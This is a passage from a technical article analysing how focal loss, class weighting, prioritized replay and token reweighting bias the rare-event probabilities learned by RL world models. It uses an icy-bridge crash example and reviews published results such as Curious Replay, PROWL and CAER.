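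Let p_t be the probability that the model gave to the outcome that actually occurred. The ordinary loss is −log p_t, and the focal loss is

−(1 − p_t)^γ · log p_t.

The exponent γ sets how quickly an example loses influence as the model assigns more probability to its correct class, and γ = 0 gives ordinary likelihood training. Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2. At that setting, an example whose correct class has probability 0.99 keeps 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, of its loss, while one at 0.1 keeps 0.9², or 81%.

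Suppose a model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99 at each of 100,000 background locations in an image and 0.1 at each of ten objects. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the background contributes about 1,005 nats and the objects 23, so the objects make up 2% of the total loss. With focal loss at γ = 2, the background contributes 0.1 and the objects 18.7, so the objects make up more than 99%.

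The detector that Lin and colleagues trained this way scored 39.1 on the COCO benchmark, above the best published results for a single model at the time. They also added a class weight, which improved accuracy slightly.

A new classifier usually gives both classes equal probability, so losses on the common class dominate early training and can make it unstable. Lin and colleagues instead started the rare class at a low probability, such as 0.01, and found that this stabilized training with either loss. The starting probability doesn't change the optimum, so a crash head can also start near the recorded crash rate and still converge to the true probabilities.

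### How a 0.1% risk becomes 7%

A background patch is easy to classify because it looks like background, but before the outcome, a safe crossing of the icy bridge looks exactly like one that ends in a crash. Focal loss still treats the safe crossing as easy whenever the model gives crashes a low probability, even if that probability is correct.

Let p be the true crash probability and q the model's. The expected focal loss is

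−p(1 − q)^γ log q − (1 − p) q^γ log(1 − q).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

p · φ(q) = (1 − p) · φ(1 − q), where φ(q) = (1 − q)^γ / q − γ(1 − q)^(γ−1) log q.

For γ = 0, φ(q) is 1/q and the solution is q = p. For γ = 2 and p = 0.001, the solution is q ≈ 0.073. There φ(q) is about 16.7 and φ(1 − q) about 0.0167, which balances the two sides. For rare events the solution is roughly

q ≈ (p / (γ + 1))^(1/(γ+1)).

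At γ = 2 the prediction is the cube root of p/3, so it halves only when the hazard becomes eight times rarer.

Training pushes the model's crash estimate above the correct value of 0.1%. At 0.1%, a crash keeps 99.8% of its loss and a safe crossing keeps one millionth, so the estimate rises until safe crossings have enough weight to offset the crashes.

| Exponent γ | Fitted crash probability | Predicted cost of crossing |
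| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary likelihood) | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.3% | about 230 |
| 2 | 7.3% | about 730 |
| 4 | 18% | about 1,800 |

No class weight is involved here, yet at γ = 2 the distortion is as large as that from a crash weight of 78.

The fitted probability still rises with the true one, so the model ranks single risks correctly, but it can misrank risks that accumulate over a rollout. Ten crossings at 0.1% each carry about the same total risk as one crossing at 1%, but a model at the focal-loss optimum for γ = 2 estimates the total risk at 53% for the ten crossings and 15% for the one. A planner using this model would therefore choose the single crossing, even though the ten are no riskier.

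Constrained agents, which must keep their total cost within a budget, would misjudge that total. Suppose an agent may take at most 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, and its policy averages one. If each step carries the same 0.1% risk, a cost head trained with γ = 2 predicts 73 unsafe steps, and the agent rejects a policy that is well within the limit.

Focal loss also does little to speed up learning about a random crash. Suppose the model's estimate is 1 in 10,000 and the truth is 1 in 1,000. The average upward pull on the log-odds is 0.0009 under the ordinary loss and 0.0010 under focal loss with γ = 2. Focal loss gets this small increase by removing the downward pull of the safe crossings, not by amplifying the crashes, and that downward pull should stop the estimate at the right value. Any real gain has to come from the rest of the data, because steps that really are predictable no longer dominate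 the updates of a shared network.

### Corrections and calibration

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2021) worked out the general theory in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*. They proved that the minimizer of the focal loss picks the most likely class correctly but doesn't give the true class probabilities. They also derived a formula that recovers those probabilities without retraining. For two classes it amounts to

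p = φ(1 − q) / (φ(q) + φ(1 − q)),

which turns 0.073 back into 0.001. Dividing the odds by a fixed number would not work, because the distortion varies with the risk. At γ = 2 the odds are 78 times too high for a true risk of 0.1%, but only 4 times too high for a true risk of 10%. If the loss also includes a class weight, the developer divides the recovered odds by that weight afterwards.

The formula magnifies small errors in rare probabilities. If training stops at 0.080 instead of 0.073, the corrected estimate is 0.0013, a third too high.

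Focal loss can nevertheless improve calibration. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) found that image and text classifiers trained with it were better calibrated than those trained with the ordinary loss. Large networks tend to be overconfident, and focal loss partly offsets this by making predictions less extreme. At γ = 2, for example, predicting 69% minimizes the expected loss for an outcome with a true probability of 90%.

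Focal loss might likewise make crash predictions more accurate when a network has partly memorized its data and predicts far too few crashes. But nobody can calculate in advance how much of the distortion will remain, and the correction formula assumes that all of it will. If a prediction of 0.1% is already correct, the formula changes it to about 3 in a billion, so the formula needs the same check against held-out data as the odds correction.

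### Pixel changes in Atari games

Four recent systems apply these losses to dynamics models. None of the groups reports a run that removes only the class or focal weighting, so any effect on rare events can't be separated from the effects of other design choices. The systems also differ in whether distorted probabilities can affect the agent's decisions.

*From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes existing world models event-aware by adding a head that predicts which pixels are about to change in a statistically surprising way. For images, Peng and colleagues train this head with focal loss at γ = 4 and a class weight of 0.15. If that weight applies to the changing pixels, as in Lin and colleagues' definition, the loss is lowest when the head predicts about 13% for a pixel with a 0.1% chance of changing. These distorted probabilities mostly can't affect the policy's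 decisions, because the policy never uses them and the head only influences what the latent state records.

Removing the entire head lowered the average score on six Atari games by about 0.4, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. That test doesn't isolate the effect of the focal loss, because a head trained with the ordinary loss might have helped as much.

Peng and colleagues varied a related weight in their Dreamer-based version, which also halves the loss for reconstructing pixels that don't change. Halving this loss raised the average score on the six games from 2.13 to 2.50, but removing it entirely lowered the score to 2.08. The results differed between games. In *Breakout*, the score rose from 49 to 72 with the halved loss and fell to 16 with none, while in *Up N Down* it rose with each reduction. Peng and colleagues had also tuned their settings on the same six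 games, which probably makes halving the loss look better than it is.

During training, the method omits the event loss for any frame in which at least half of the pixels change at once, because such a change usually marks a break between scenes. A crash that jolts the camera could also change that many pixels, in which case the event loss would be omitted for a frame that shows a hazard.

### Impossible actions in planning puzzles

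Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers to predict whether each action in a sequence is possible in the current state. They used five classical planning domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. Their focal loss has γ = 1 and class weights of 0.999 for impossible actions and 0.001 for possible ones.

The training sequences draw possible and impossible moves with equal probability, so this is not inverse-frequency weighting. Because the domains are deterministic, each action's true probability of being possible is 0 or 1, and the best prediction is the same under any positive weights. Núñez-Molina and colleagues also round the outputs to 0 or 1. On the icy bridge, where crashes are random, the same settings would produce a crash probability of 50%.

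Núñez-Molina and colleagues tested two architectures. The more successful one, a nearly standard transformer, led to valid plans for at least 98% of problems in the larger version of every domain when the training sequences explicitly included the starting state. In its few failures, the planner found no plan, which they attribute to the model marking possible actions as impossible. A heavy weight on impossible actions would encourage that error.

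The other architecture, trained with the same loss, accepted some impossible actions and rejected some possible ones. On a small maze with the same kind of training sequence, the planner produced a plan containing an impossible action for 52% of problems and found no plan for another 38%. So a weight of 0.999 did not reliably stop the model from missing impossible actions.

### Rare rewards in network defense

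The distortion matters more in CyberWorld because the policy learns from the predicted rewards. The agent defends a simulated network by placing decoy computers. Large rewards come from rare events, mainly an attacker touching a decoy or the agent deploying too many decoys, which incurs a penalty of 5,000.

Masukawa and colleagues weight both the reward loss and the state loss. In each training batch, the steps with a reward or penalty of at least 50 share half of the weight in the reward loss, and all other steps share the other half. In the loss for the network's state, every attribute that has just changed gets a weight of 5.

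When classes are balanced within each batch of 256 steps, a single rare step counts as much as the other 255 together. If a batch has no rare step, its loss is a plain average. For an unpredictable event that occurs on 1 step in 1,000, about 77% of batches would contain no example, assuming steps are independent. The fitted probability would then be about 11%, compared with 50% under full class balancing and a true value of 0.1%. The bias depends on batch size, which developers normally choose for other reasons.

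On a network of 15 computers, the version of CyberWorld that uses the network's connections overtook a simple scripted defense after 3,600 to 15,800 steps, depending on the attack. PPO, a standard method without a dynamics model, needed more than two million steps or never overtook it. Late in training against one type of attack, this version of CyberWorld received 1.7 decoy penalties per 100 episodes, while an agent with the same encoder but no dynamics model received 221.

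Masukawa and colleagues argue that the policy can avoid the penalty only if the model represents it, and the balanced loss is meant to make the model do so. But the loss weights were not enough by themselves. Another version that had the same weights but did not use the network's connections received 55 penalties per 100 episodes against a different attack.

Masukawa and colleagues also show one rollout in which the model had to predict without new observations. It predicted most of the network's state roughly correctly but missed new alerts. The predicted reward often stayed near zero when the attacker touched a decoy, and large penalties appeared at the wrong times. Balanced weights should instead make a model predict too many rare rewards. A likely explanation, consistent with Dreamer's design, is that the weights act on heads that read observed states, while rollouts depend on latent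 predictions that the weights barely affect. However, a single rollout is only an illustration.

### Won and lost games

In *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, Nguyen and Lee (2025) use a weighted loss that affects the rollouts. Their agent reads a short description of a grid game, then has to collect a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. Wins are rare early in training and defeats are rare later. Nguyen and Lee worried that a model trained on few of them would generalize poorly.

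They sort episodes into classes by total reward, which in this game can be 1.5, −0.5 or −1. They then multiply the loss for predicting rewards and episode endings by

√(episodes in the buffer / episodes in the same class).

If wins make up 90% of the buffer and one losing class makes up 5%, each episode in that class counts about 4.2 times as much as a win. The loss includes predictions several steps ahead, which the model makes from its own predicted latent states, so the weights train it to predict defeats as well as recognize them.

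The weight applies to every step of a lost episode, including harmless moves made long before the defeat, so the model learns to overestimate the chance of losing from those positions. Early in training, when wins are the rare class, it overestimates the chance of winning instead. An odds correction would have to change with the contents of the buffer.

Nguyen and Lee also changed how the agent draws episodes from its buffer. Count-based replay favors recent experience, and adversarial replay favors experience that the model predicts badly. Both the loss weights and adversarial replay can give rare defeats more influence, and no test separates their effects. With everything switched on, the agent won 97% of new games in which the characters moved as in training. But extra weight on recorded defeats doesn't add situations missing from the recordings, and after training on a single combination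 of movements, the agent won only 52% of games with other combinations.

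## Prioritized replay for training the model

Prioritized replay scores every transition in the replay buffer, usually by the size of the agent's error on it, and draws high-scoring transitions for training more often. The model therefore trains repeatedly on a crash it failed to predict, even if nobody has labeled it as a crash. But random events also produce large errors, which further training can't remove.

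### The standard method

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, developed the method for agents that learn a value function without a dynamics model. Their score comes from the value error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which compares the estimated value of a state with the reward and the next state's value that followed. Transition i has priority p_i = |δ_i| + ε, where the small constant ε keeps the priority above zero. Training draws the transition with probability

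P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α.

The exponent α sets how strongly priorities affect sampling. At α = 0 all transitions are equally likely to be drawn, and at α = 1 the probability of drawing a transition is proportional to its priority. New transitions enter the buffer with the highest current priority, so that training uses each of them at least once. After that, the agent updates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition, because rescoring the whole buffer would take too long.

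Uneven sampling changes the distribution the agent learns from. To correct for this, Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by an importance weight,

w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. With β = 1 the weights fully cancel the uneven sampling, and with β = 0 they do nothing. In the version with α = 0.6, β starts at 0.4 and rises to 1 by the end of training. Schaul and colleagues reason that a small bias matters little while the policy and the value estimates are still changing.

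Suppose the truck's value function correctly assigns crossing the icy bridge a value of −10. Ignoring discounting, the value error is 10 for a safe crossing and −9,990 for a crash. With α = 0.6, training draws each crash 63 times as often as each safe crossing. At β = 0.4, the importance weights partly offset this, so a crash has 12 times the influence of a safe crossing. At β = 1, the two have equal influence and the estimates stay unbiased. Almost every batch of 64 crossings still contains a crash, which makes the updates steadier than under uniform sampling.

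Prioritization improved the scores of DQN, a game-playing agent, on 41 of 49 Atari games and raised its median score from 48% to 106% of human level. The same formulas are still used. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applies them to language models.

In a small test closer to the problem of rare events, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training images for five of the ten handwritten digits. They then sampled each image in proportion to its most recent error, without importance weights. On a balanced test set, the network beat one trained with uniform sampling. It came close to a network trained with a weight of 100 on the rare digits, although the sampling method did not use information about which digits were rare. However, each image has one correct label, so the test does not cover cases like a bridge crossing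 that can end in two ways.

### Value error and model error

An agent with a dynamics model can also set priorities by model error, the loss on its prediction of the next state. Model error and value error can rank transitions differently. If the truck stops at an unexpected but harmless angle, the model error is large and the value error is small. If the model predicts crashes well but the value function assigns a wrecked truck a value near zero instead of a large negative one, the value error may be large, and training the dynamics model on more crashes won't fix it.

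Both measures depend on what happened next, so using either without importance weights biases the fitted probabilities. For example, a model that predicts the probability of a crash might be trained with priorities of (loss + 0.01)^0.7. If the model gives crashes their true probability of 0.1%, a crash has a loss of 6.9 nats and a safe crossing has a loss of 0.001. Training then draws each crash 91 times as often as each safe crossing, which pushes the predicted probability up. As it rises, the loss on crashes falls and the loss on safe crossings grows, until the prediction settles at about 2.5%. The planner then computes a crossing cost of 250 instead of 10.

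Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, proved a similar result for squared error. If training draws examples in proportion to their absolute error, the average update points in the same direction as uniform sampling with a cubic loss, |error|³. For an outcome coded as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the best prediction m under the cubic loss satisfies

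m / (1 − m) = √(p / (1 − p)).

The fitted odds are the square root of the true odds, so a true risk of 0.1% is fitted as 3.1%. This bias comes with faster early learning. Pan and colleagues proved that the cubic loss reduces large errors faster because its gradient grows with the square of the error.

In practice, outdated priorities weaken that advantage. When Pan and colleagues fitted a small network to a noisy wave, prioritized sampling worked much better if they rescored every example after each update rather than only the examples just used. Its advantage over uniform sampling also shrank when they cut the training set to 400 examples. Both limits matter for crashes. A crash that the model once predicted well can keep a low priority long after the model's predictions of it have worsened, and 10 crashes cover few of the ways a truck can slide off a bridge.

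Schaul and colleagues' argument for tolerating bias early in training is also weaker for dynamics models. A value function's targets change as the policy changes, but the probability of a crash on ice stays the same. A planner also uses the model throughout training, including while β is still low.

### Curious Replay

Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, adapted prioritized replay to Dreamer. They had noticed that the agent adapted slowly to changes in its environment, because uniform sampling spent most of the training on old experience. Their priority for a transition is

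p_i = c · β^(v_i) + (|L_i| + ε)^α,

where v_i is the number of times training has already used the transition and L_i is the model's loss on it. Here β is not the exponent of an importance weight but the rate at which the count term shrinks. Nguyen and Lee borrowed both terms for their grid-game agent.

With Kauvar and colleagues' settings (c = 10,000, β = 0.7, α = 0.7 and ε = 0.01), the count term falls by 30% each time a transition is used and drops below 1 after about 26 uses. It briefly increases training on all new transitions, whatever their outcome, so only the loss term favors crashes over safe crossings. The algorithm has no importance weights to correct for this.

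The main test was Crafter, a survival game in which some achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, players must make a stone pickaxe before they can collect iron. The score combines the success rates of all the achievements, and people score about 50%.

| How DreamerV3 draws training data | Crafter score |
| --- | --- |
| Uniformly | 14.5% |
| By visit count only | 16.2% |
| By value error | 17.0% |
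| By model loss only | 17.3% |
| By visit count and model loss (Curious Replay) | 19.4% |

Kauvar and colleagues found that Curious Replay trained the model more often on moments when the agent held a resource it had only recently learned to obtain. These moments are rare at first and important for later achievements, so the finding is some evidence that error-based replay can help a model learn rare, useful transitions. But the score measures the agent's achievements, not how accurately the model predicted those moments.

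In another test, an agent explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a ball appeared. With Curious Replay, it started interacting with the ball more than six times as quickly, and its model learned to predict the ball sooner.

The benefit mostly disappeared in environments that didn't change. Across 20 standard control tasks, DreamerV3 averaged 735 with Curious Replay and 740 without it, while the older DreamerV2 averaged 644 with it and 716 without. Performance dropped on tasks such as swinging up a pole for a sparse reward, and Kauvar and colleagues did not determine the cause. They acknowledge that the priority may not suit a task that needs accuracy in one very specific part of the world, as is the case at the bridge.

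### Adding reward to the score

Bierling, Pasero and colleagues (2025), in *DreamerV3-XP*, added the agent's reward to the priority. They score a whole trajectory by

s = (λ_r + λ_δ δ) R + λ_ε ε,

where R is its total reward, δ its value error, ε the model's error in reconstructing the images, and the λs are constants. A trajectory scores high if it earned a lot of reward, and a large value error raises the score further.

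For hazards, this formula has the opposite of the intended effect. If a trip ends in a crash with a total reward of −10,000, the first term is strongly negative, and a larger value error makes it more negative. The agent therefore replays the crash less often than an ordinary trip, unless the images were very hard to reconstruct.

Bierling and colleagues report that prioritized replay gave a lower dynamics loss than uniform replay on all five tasks they tried, with at most two runs per task. However, they measured this loss on each agent's training data, and replaying similar high-reward trajectories can lower it without making the model more accurate elsewhere.

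### Random outcomes keep a high error

Replay that prioritizes transitions with high prediction error can keep drawing ones whose outcomes no model could have predicted. Researchers who study curiosity in artificial agents often call a similar problem the "noisy TV". An agent rewarded for finding things it can't predict may keep watching a television showing static, because it can never predict the next frame.

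In the earlier buffer of 10,000 crossings, 10 ended in crashes. If the model has the correct probabilities and priorities are (loss + 0.01)^0.7, crashes make up about 8% of draws. If wind also blew leaves across the camera on 1,000 of the safe crossings, adding 3 nats of loss that no model can remove, those crossings make up 84% of draws and the share of crashes falls to 1.5%.

Kauvar and colleagues argue that replay is less vulnerable than exploration because the recorded outcomes are fixed and the model only has to fit them. This is true of a model that memorizes its data, but one that generalizes properly should keep predicting a 0.1% risk for each crossing, so its loss on every recorded crash stays at 6.9 nats.

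Curious Replay also did as well as uniform replay on a walking robot whose background changed to a random image at every step. But this noise affected every transition, so it probably raised all the priorities by similar amounts. Noise becomes a problem for prioritized replay when some transitions are much noisier than others.

Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tested uneven noise in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*. Their agent estimated values along a chain of states where only the last step gave a reward, and they added random noise to that reward. The noise hurt simple prioritization by value error, but the full method of Schaul and colleagues, which uses importance weights and milder priorities, still performed well.

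Panahi and colleagues proposed setting priority by the size of the expected error in the value estimate. A second estimator learns this expected error by averaging over possible outcomes. On the bridge, if the value estimate of −10 is correct, the errors of −9,990 and 10 average to zero across crossings, so every crossing gets a priority of zero. If the estimate is −1, the expected error is −9, and safe crossings get the same extra priority as crashes. This priority depends only on the state and action, so it doesn't bias the fitted crash probability.

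With neural networks, expected-error priorities usually did no better than uniform sampling, and no prioritized method consistently beat it on control tasks. Panahi and colleagues conclude that noise can't fully explain these results. They suspect that sampling a few transitions very often also causes a network to generalize wrongly from them to other states.

### Prioritizing by learning progress

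Another remedy is to prioritize by learning progress, or how much the model's error is shrinking. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this for exploration in 1991. The error on television static stays large, so static yields little reward.

Schaul and colleagues suggested prioritizing transitions for replay by the difference between their current error and their error when training last used them. In their early experiments, this did no better than using the current error alone. They note that their environments were nearly deterministic, so there was little noise to avoid, and that training on other transitions in the meantime makes the difference noisy.

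Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, instead estimate how much error will remain after training. A second network, the critic, takes a state and action and learns to predict the model's error just after each update. The agent's exploration reward is

current error − error predicted by the critic.

The critic only has to learn how hard a transition is to predict, which is easier than predicting the next state, so it can identify noise before the model has finished learning. In a simple grid world with some random transitions, this reward produced a more accurate model in less time than rewards based on raw error or visit counts. Bhaskara and Wang used the method to choose where to explore and didn't test it for replay.

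Before using the difference between the model's loss and the critic's prediction as a replay priority, the agent would have to average it over similar states and actions, as Panahi and colleagues do with value errors. Even when the model has the correct crash probability, a recorded crash has a loss of 6.9 nats, while the critic should predict the average loss of 0.0079 nats per crossing. The difference therefore stays large for that transition, even though it averages zero over all crossings.

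Even then, learning progress wouldn't give crashes much priority. If the model's predicted crash probability is 1 in 10,000, the removable part of its loss is the same 0.0014 nats per crossing that likelihood training tends to neglect. Measuring progress keeps training away from noise, but it doesn't account for the fact that an error about crashes does more harm than an error about leaves.

### PROWL: searching for the model's mistakes

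Replay can only reuse what the agent has recorded. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) combines prioritized replay with a policy that looks for new situations the model predicts badly. The model has 1.3 billion parameters and predicts Minecraft video from the player's actions. It is pretrained on recordings of people searching for caves.

The method then repeats these steps:

1. An adversarial policy plays an episode in the real game.
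2. The model predicts the video that the same actions should produce, and the policy earns more reward the further the prediction is from the real video.
3. The episode goes into a buffer that holds the 256 highest-scoring episodes.
4. After every 24 episodes, the model trains on a mixture drawn half from this buffer, with high scores favored, and half from the original human recordings.
5. The updated model rescores the whole buffer, so the priorities don't go stale.

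A policy rewarded for causing errors may behave bizarrely. To keep it close to ordinary play, Güzel and colleagues add a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from those of an existing Minecraft-playing policy.

The score of an episode in the buffer is

z(latent error) + λ · z(motion error) + change in latent error since the last rescoring.

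Latent error measures the difference between compressed versions of the predicted and real frames, and motion error measures the difference in how their pixels move. The function z rescales each error relative to the rest of the buffer. Güzel and colleagues call the last term learning progress, but it works differently from Schmidhuber's. An episode loses priority while its error is falling and keeps it when the error stops falling, so the term does not protect against noise.

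The comparison model went through the same procedure for the same number of updates, except that the existing policy played all the episodes and no adversary was trained. The table gives the latent errors.

| Test clips | Before | Matched extra training | PROWL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three new tasks, all 300 clips | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Three new tasks, hardest 30 clips | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.903 |
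| Failures found by other adversaries | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.685 |
| Cave searching, as in the original data | 0.557 | 0.544 | 0.526 |

On the hardest tenth of the new clips, the matched training accounts for 83% of the improvement and the adversary for the rest. PROWL's latent error is 2.5% lower than the matched model's across all the clips and 1.6% lower on the hardest tenth. Its motion error is 3.9% lower across all the clips and 6.9% lower on the hardest tenth, so the adversary seems to help most with predicting motion in difficult clips.

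Accuracy on the original task also improved, so these results show no trade-off between hard cases and ordinary ones. But the first two rows come from a version of PROWL with a looser anchor than the version in the last two, and each version was trained only once, so the results don't establish that a single model improves on both.

This comparison doesn't test prioritization itself, because the comparison model also used the prioritized buffer. The last two columns differ only in who collected the data. A run that sampled uniformly from the same buffer would show whether the priority scores helped, but Güzel and colleagues don't report one.

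The anchor was essential because large errors alone were a poor guide to useful training data. With the weakest penalty, the policy learned to swing the camera wildly, about twice as fast as the other versions late in training. The model's error on the buffer stayed high, and the policy found none of the new action combinations that the other versions discovered.

With a hazard like the icy bridge, an adversary that drives onto the ice more often makes crossings more frequent, but 1 crossing in 1,000 still ends in a crash. Keeping only the episodes with the largest errors then discards most of the safe crossings and retains the crashes, which biases the model toward overestimating the probability of a crash. The human recordings in the other half of the mixture reduce this bias but don't remove it.

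### Sampling evenly by task

Selecting transitions by situation instead of by error avoids a bias toward noisy transitions and surprising outcomes. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, did this for a video model trained on 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and Atari games. Each task has 260 episodes, but they range from 25 to 1,000 steps, so uniform sampling of frames draws 26% of the data from the 20 largest tasks and only 0.7% from the 20 smallest.

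Hansen and Wang gave every task the same chance of selection, which raises the share of the 20 smallest tasks to 10%. The task is known before the outcome, so this works as an input-dependent weight.

After 30,000 more training steps for each of the model's two main parts, predicted video quality on held-out trajectories averaged 0.88 decibels higher than the base model's across the 200 tasks, or about 18% less squared pixel error. The model's predictions also became more sensitive to the agent's actions. Hansen and Wang don't make clear whether the base model received the same extra training, so some of the gain may come from training longer. Quality could also have fallen on the largest tasks, whose share of the data dropped from 26% to 10%, despite the higher average.

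They also tried loss weights and found that resampling worked better. This fits the theory that resampling gives steadier updates, but they give no numbers for the comparison.

Sampling evenly did not help on ten tasks missing from the training data. Before any further training on those tasks, video quality was 12.44 decibels below that of repeating the last frame, and with even sampling it was 12.52 below. The missing information had to come from new data, so Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task by planning toward states where the model was likely to fail. They judged this by how much a predicted frame changed when the model decoded and re-encoded it. They divided this signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes score high even when the model predicts them well.

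Training on these trajectories brought video quality to 3.00 decibels above the repeated frame, compared with 2.66 for trajectories from random actions. The difference was larger when the agent planned with the models. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.325 with the targeted data and 0.228 with the random data, although each score is based on only three episodes per task.

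## Weighting parts of a predicted scene

So far, loss weights have mostly applied to whole transitions. In a video world model, a transition is an entire frame or clip, and the part that matters for a decision may be only a small part of it. Averaging the loss therefore dilutes a rare event twice, across all the recorded clips and across the parts of its own clip.

### How the background dilutes an event

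A video model usually compresses a clip into a grid of tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture over a few frames. The training loss is the squared error averaged over all tokens. *IMPACT* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot-arm model on 17-frame clips of 1280 by 704 pixels. With one token for each 16-by-16-pixel patch over four frames, the model has about 14,000 future tokens to predict per clip. In a driving clip of the same size, a pedestrian 32 pixels wide and 96 pixels tall would fill about 48 of them, or 0.34%. If one clip in 1,000 shows such a pedestrian stepping into the road, these pedestrians fill about 3 in every million predicted tokens.

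*MotiF* (Wang, Azadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a clip in which 97% of the pixels never change. A model can get a fairly low loss on such a clip by repeating the first frame. A video that only repeated its first frame also beat three trained models on most quality measures in a standard image-to-video benchmark.

An event's share of the training signal is larger than its share of the tokens, because moving regions are harder to predict. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Temporal Discrepancy as Motion Prior*, found larger errors in segments with more motion. These larger errors partly offset the event's small share of the tokens, but they do not make up for a factor of several hundred thousand.

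### Weights from the effect of an action

Causal action effect reweighting (CAER), the method of Fang and colleagues, gives more weight to the tokens that depend on the agent's action. The underlying video model learns by removing noise. Training mixes the compressed clip z₀ with random noise ε to get (1 − τ)z₀ + τε, and the model predicts ε − z₀ at every token. CAER adds these steps:

1. On a random 10% of training clips, the model gets no action and learns to predict the future without it. This is action dropout.
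2. On every other clip, the model makes two extra predictions from the same half-noised clip (τ = 0.5), one with the recorded action and one without.
3. The size of the difference between the two predictions at a token is its action effect, S.
4. Dividing S by its average over the clip gives the token's weight, ρ, so the weights average 1.
5. Training multiplies the token's error by ρ and treats ρ as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by changing the weights.

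Suppose the action affects 3% of tokens ten times as strongly as the rest. The average effect is 0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × 1 = 1.27, and dividing by it gives weights of 7.9 for the strongly affected tokens and 0.79 for the rest. The strongly affected tokens' share of the total weight rises from 3% to 24%.

Because the weights average 1 within each clip, CAER never moves weight from one clip to another. A clip with a crash counts as much as a clip without one, so CAER addresses dilution within a transition but does not correct for how rare the transition is.

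Action dropout also keeps each token's average weight from falling below 0.1. Every token has a weight of 1 on the clips without actions, so its average weight is 0.9ρ + 0.1. This keeps a token in training even if the model misses the action's effect there. But the clips without actions only teach the model to predict without the action. If the model hasn't learned that a push can topple a shelf, the shelf's tokens get little weight on the clips with actions, which are the ones that would teach it.

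### When the weights speed up learning

Fang and colleagues compare one small training step under each loss. Let a_i be the usefulness of token i, meaning how quickly a step that reduces its error also reduces the average error on action-dependent tokens. With step size η, uniform training lowers that interaction error by about η times the average of a_i, and CAER lowers it by about η times the average of ρ_i a_i. Since ρ averages 1, CAER's advantage is

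η · Cov(ρ, a),

plus terms of order η². To first order, interaction error therefore falls faster than under uniform training exactly when weight and usefulness have a positive covariance. In the example above, if affected tokens have a usefulness of 1 and the others 0, interaction error falls about eight times as fast.

The covariance is probably positive, because training on an action-dependent token directly reduces that token's error, whereas training on the background reduces it only through shared parameters. However, S measures how much a token depends on the action, not how badly the model predicts it. A robot's own arm responds strongly to every command, so it keeps a high weight even after the model has learned to predict it.

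Fang and colleagues also show that when the gradients from the interaction and the background cancel, uniform training stalls but CAER can still make progress. The total error is flat there, so to first order, reducing the interaction's summed error increases the background's by the same amount. That may be a good trade for a planner, but only if the background contains nothing the planner needs.

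### The bias

The extra predictions start from a noisy version of the real future, so the weights depend on the outcome. This shifts the best prediction by the covariance of weight and target divided by the mean weight. The dropout floor keeps the mean weight at 0.1 or above, so the shift is at most ten times the covariance.

This bound doesn't limit the covariance. CAER uses separate noise for the weights and discards the sign of the action effect, which should help keep the covariance small, but Fang and colleagues don't report measuring it. Suppose tokens at the edge of the icy bridge get five times as much weight in clips where the truck slides off. Ignoring dropout, the model would then generate slides at about five times their true odds. The model could also generate too few slides, because if the slide is still visible in the half-noised clip, both predictions will include it, and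 its tokens may get a low weight.

### Matched comparisons

Fang and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter video model with each loss, keeping the starting parameters, data order and number of steps the same. LIBERO and RoboTwin are simulated robot-arm tasks. In the other two settings, the model follows a camera path or a sequence of body poses. Higher scores are better.

| Setting | Overall score, uniform | Overall score, CAER | Trajectory accuracy, uniform | Trajectory accuracy, CAER |
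| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO | 57.66 | 61.79 | 0.811 | 0.848 |
| RoboTwin | 62.35 | 63.13 | 0.278 | 0.261 |
| Camera control | 0.641 | 0.661 | 0.621 | 0.547 |
| Pose control | 0.742 | 0.775 | Not reported | Not reported |

The overall score improved in all four settings, but the individual measures give little evidence that predictions of interactions improved. On LIBERO, about three quarters of the gain came from three measures of how stable the objects, background and textures look. The score for physically plausible contact didn't improve (0.590 with uniform training, 0.589 with CAER).

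On RoboTwin, nearly all of the net gain comes from two measures of the amount of motion in the video, which increase with movement whether or not it is correct. The contact score rose slightly, from 0.651 to 0.662. *CtrlWAM* (2026) reports 66.92 for real RoboTwin recordings on the same kind of score, so CAER closed about a sixth of the gap if the two sets of test clips are comparable.

The camera results are the most worrying for a planner. Trajectory accuracy, which *iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) defines as how precisely the generated view follows the commanded camera path, fell by 12%. Sharpness and image quality also fell, but more stable brightness and color raised the average.

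Uniform training often did better than CAER at the earliest checkpoints, but CAER generally overtook it later. According to Fang and colleagues, uniform training leads early because it quickly removes background errors, which raises appearance scores, while CAER focuses more of its early training on harder tokens.

The gains also depend on the settings. Fang and colleagues tried three other dropout rates and two other noise levels. All five alternatives scored below uniform training on camera control, and four of the five did on RoboTwin. The researchers report no measure of variation between runs, so some of the default settings' advantage may be luck or tuning to the benchmarks.

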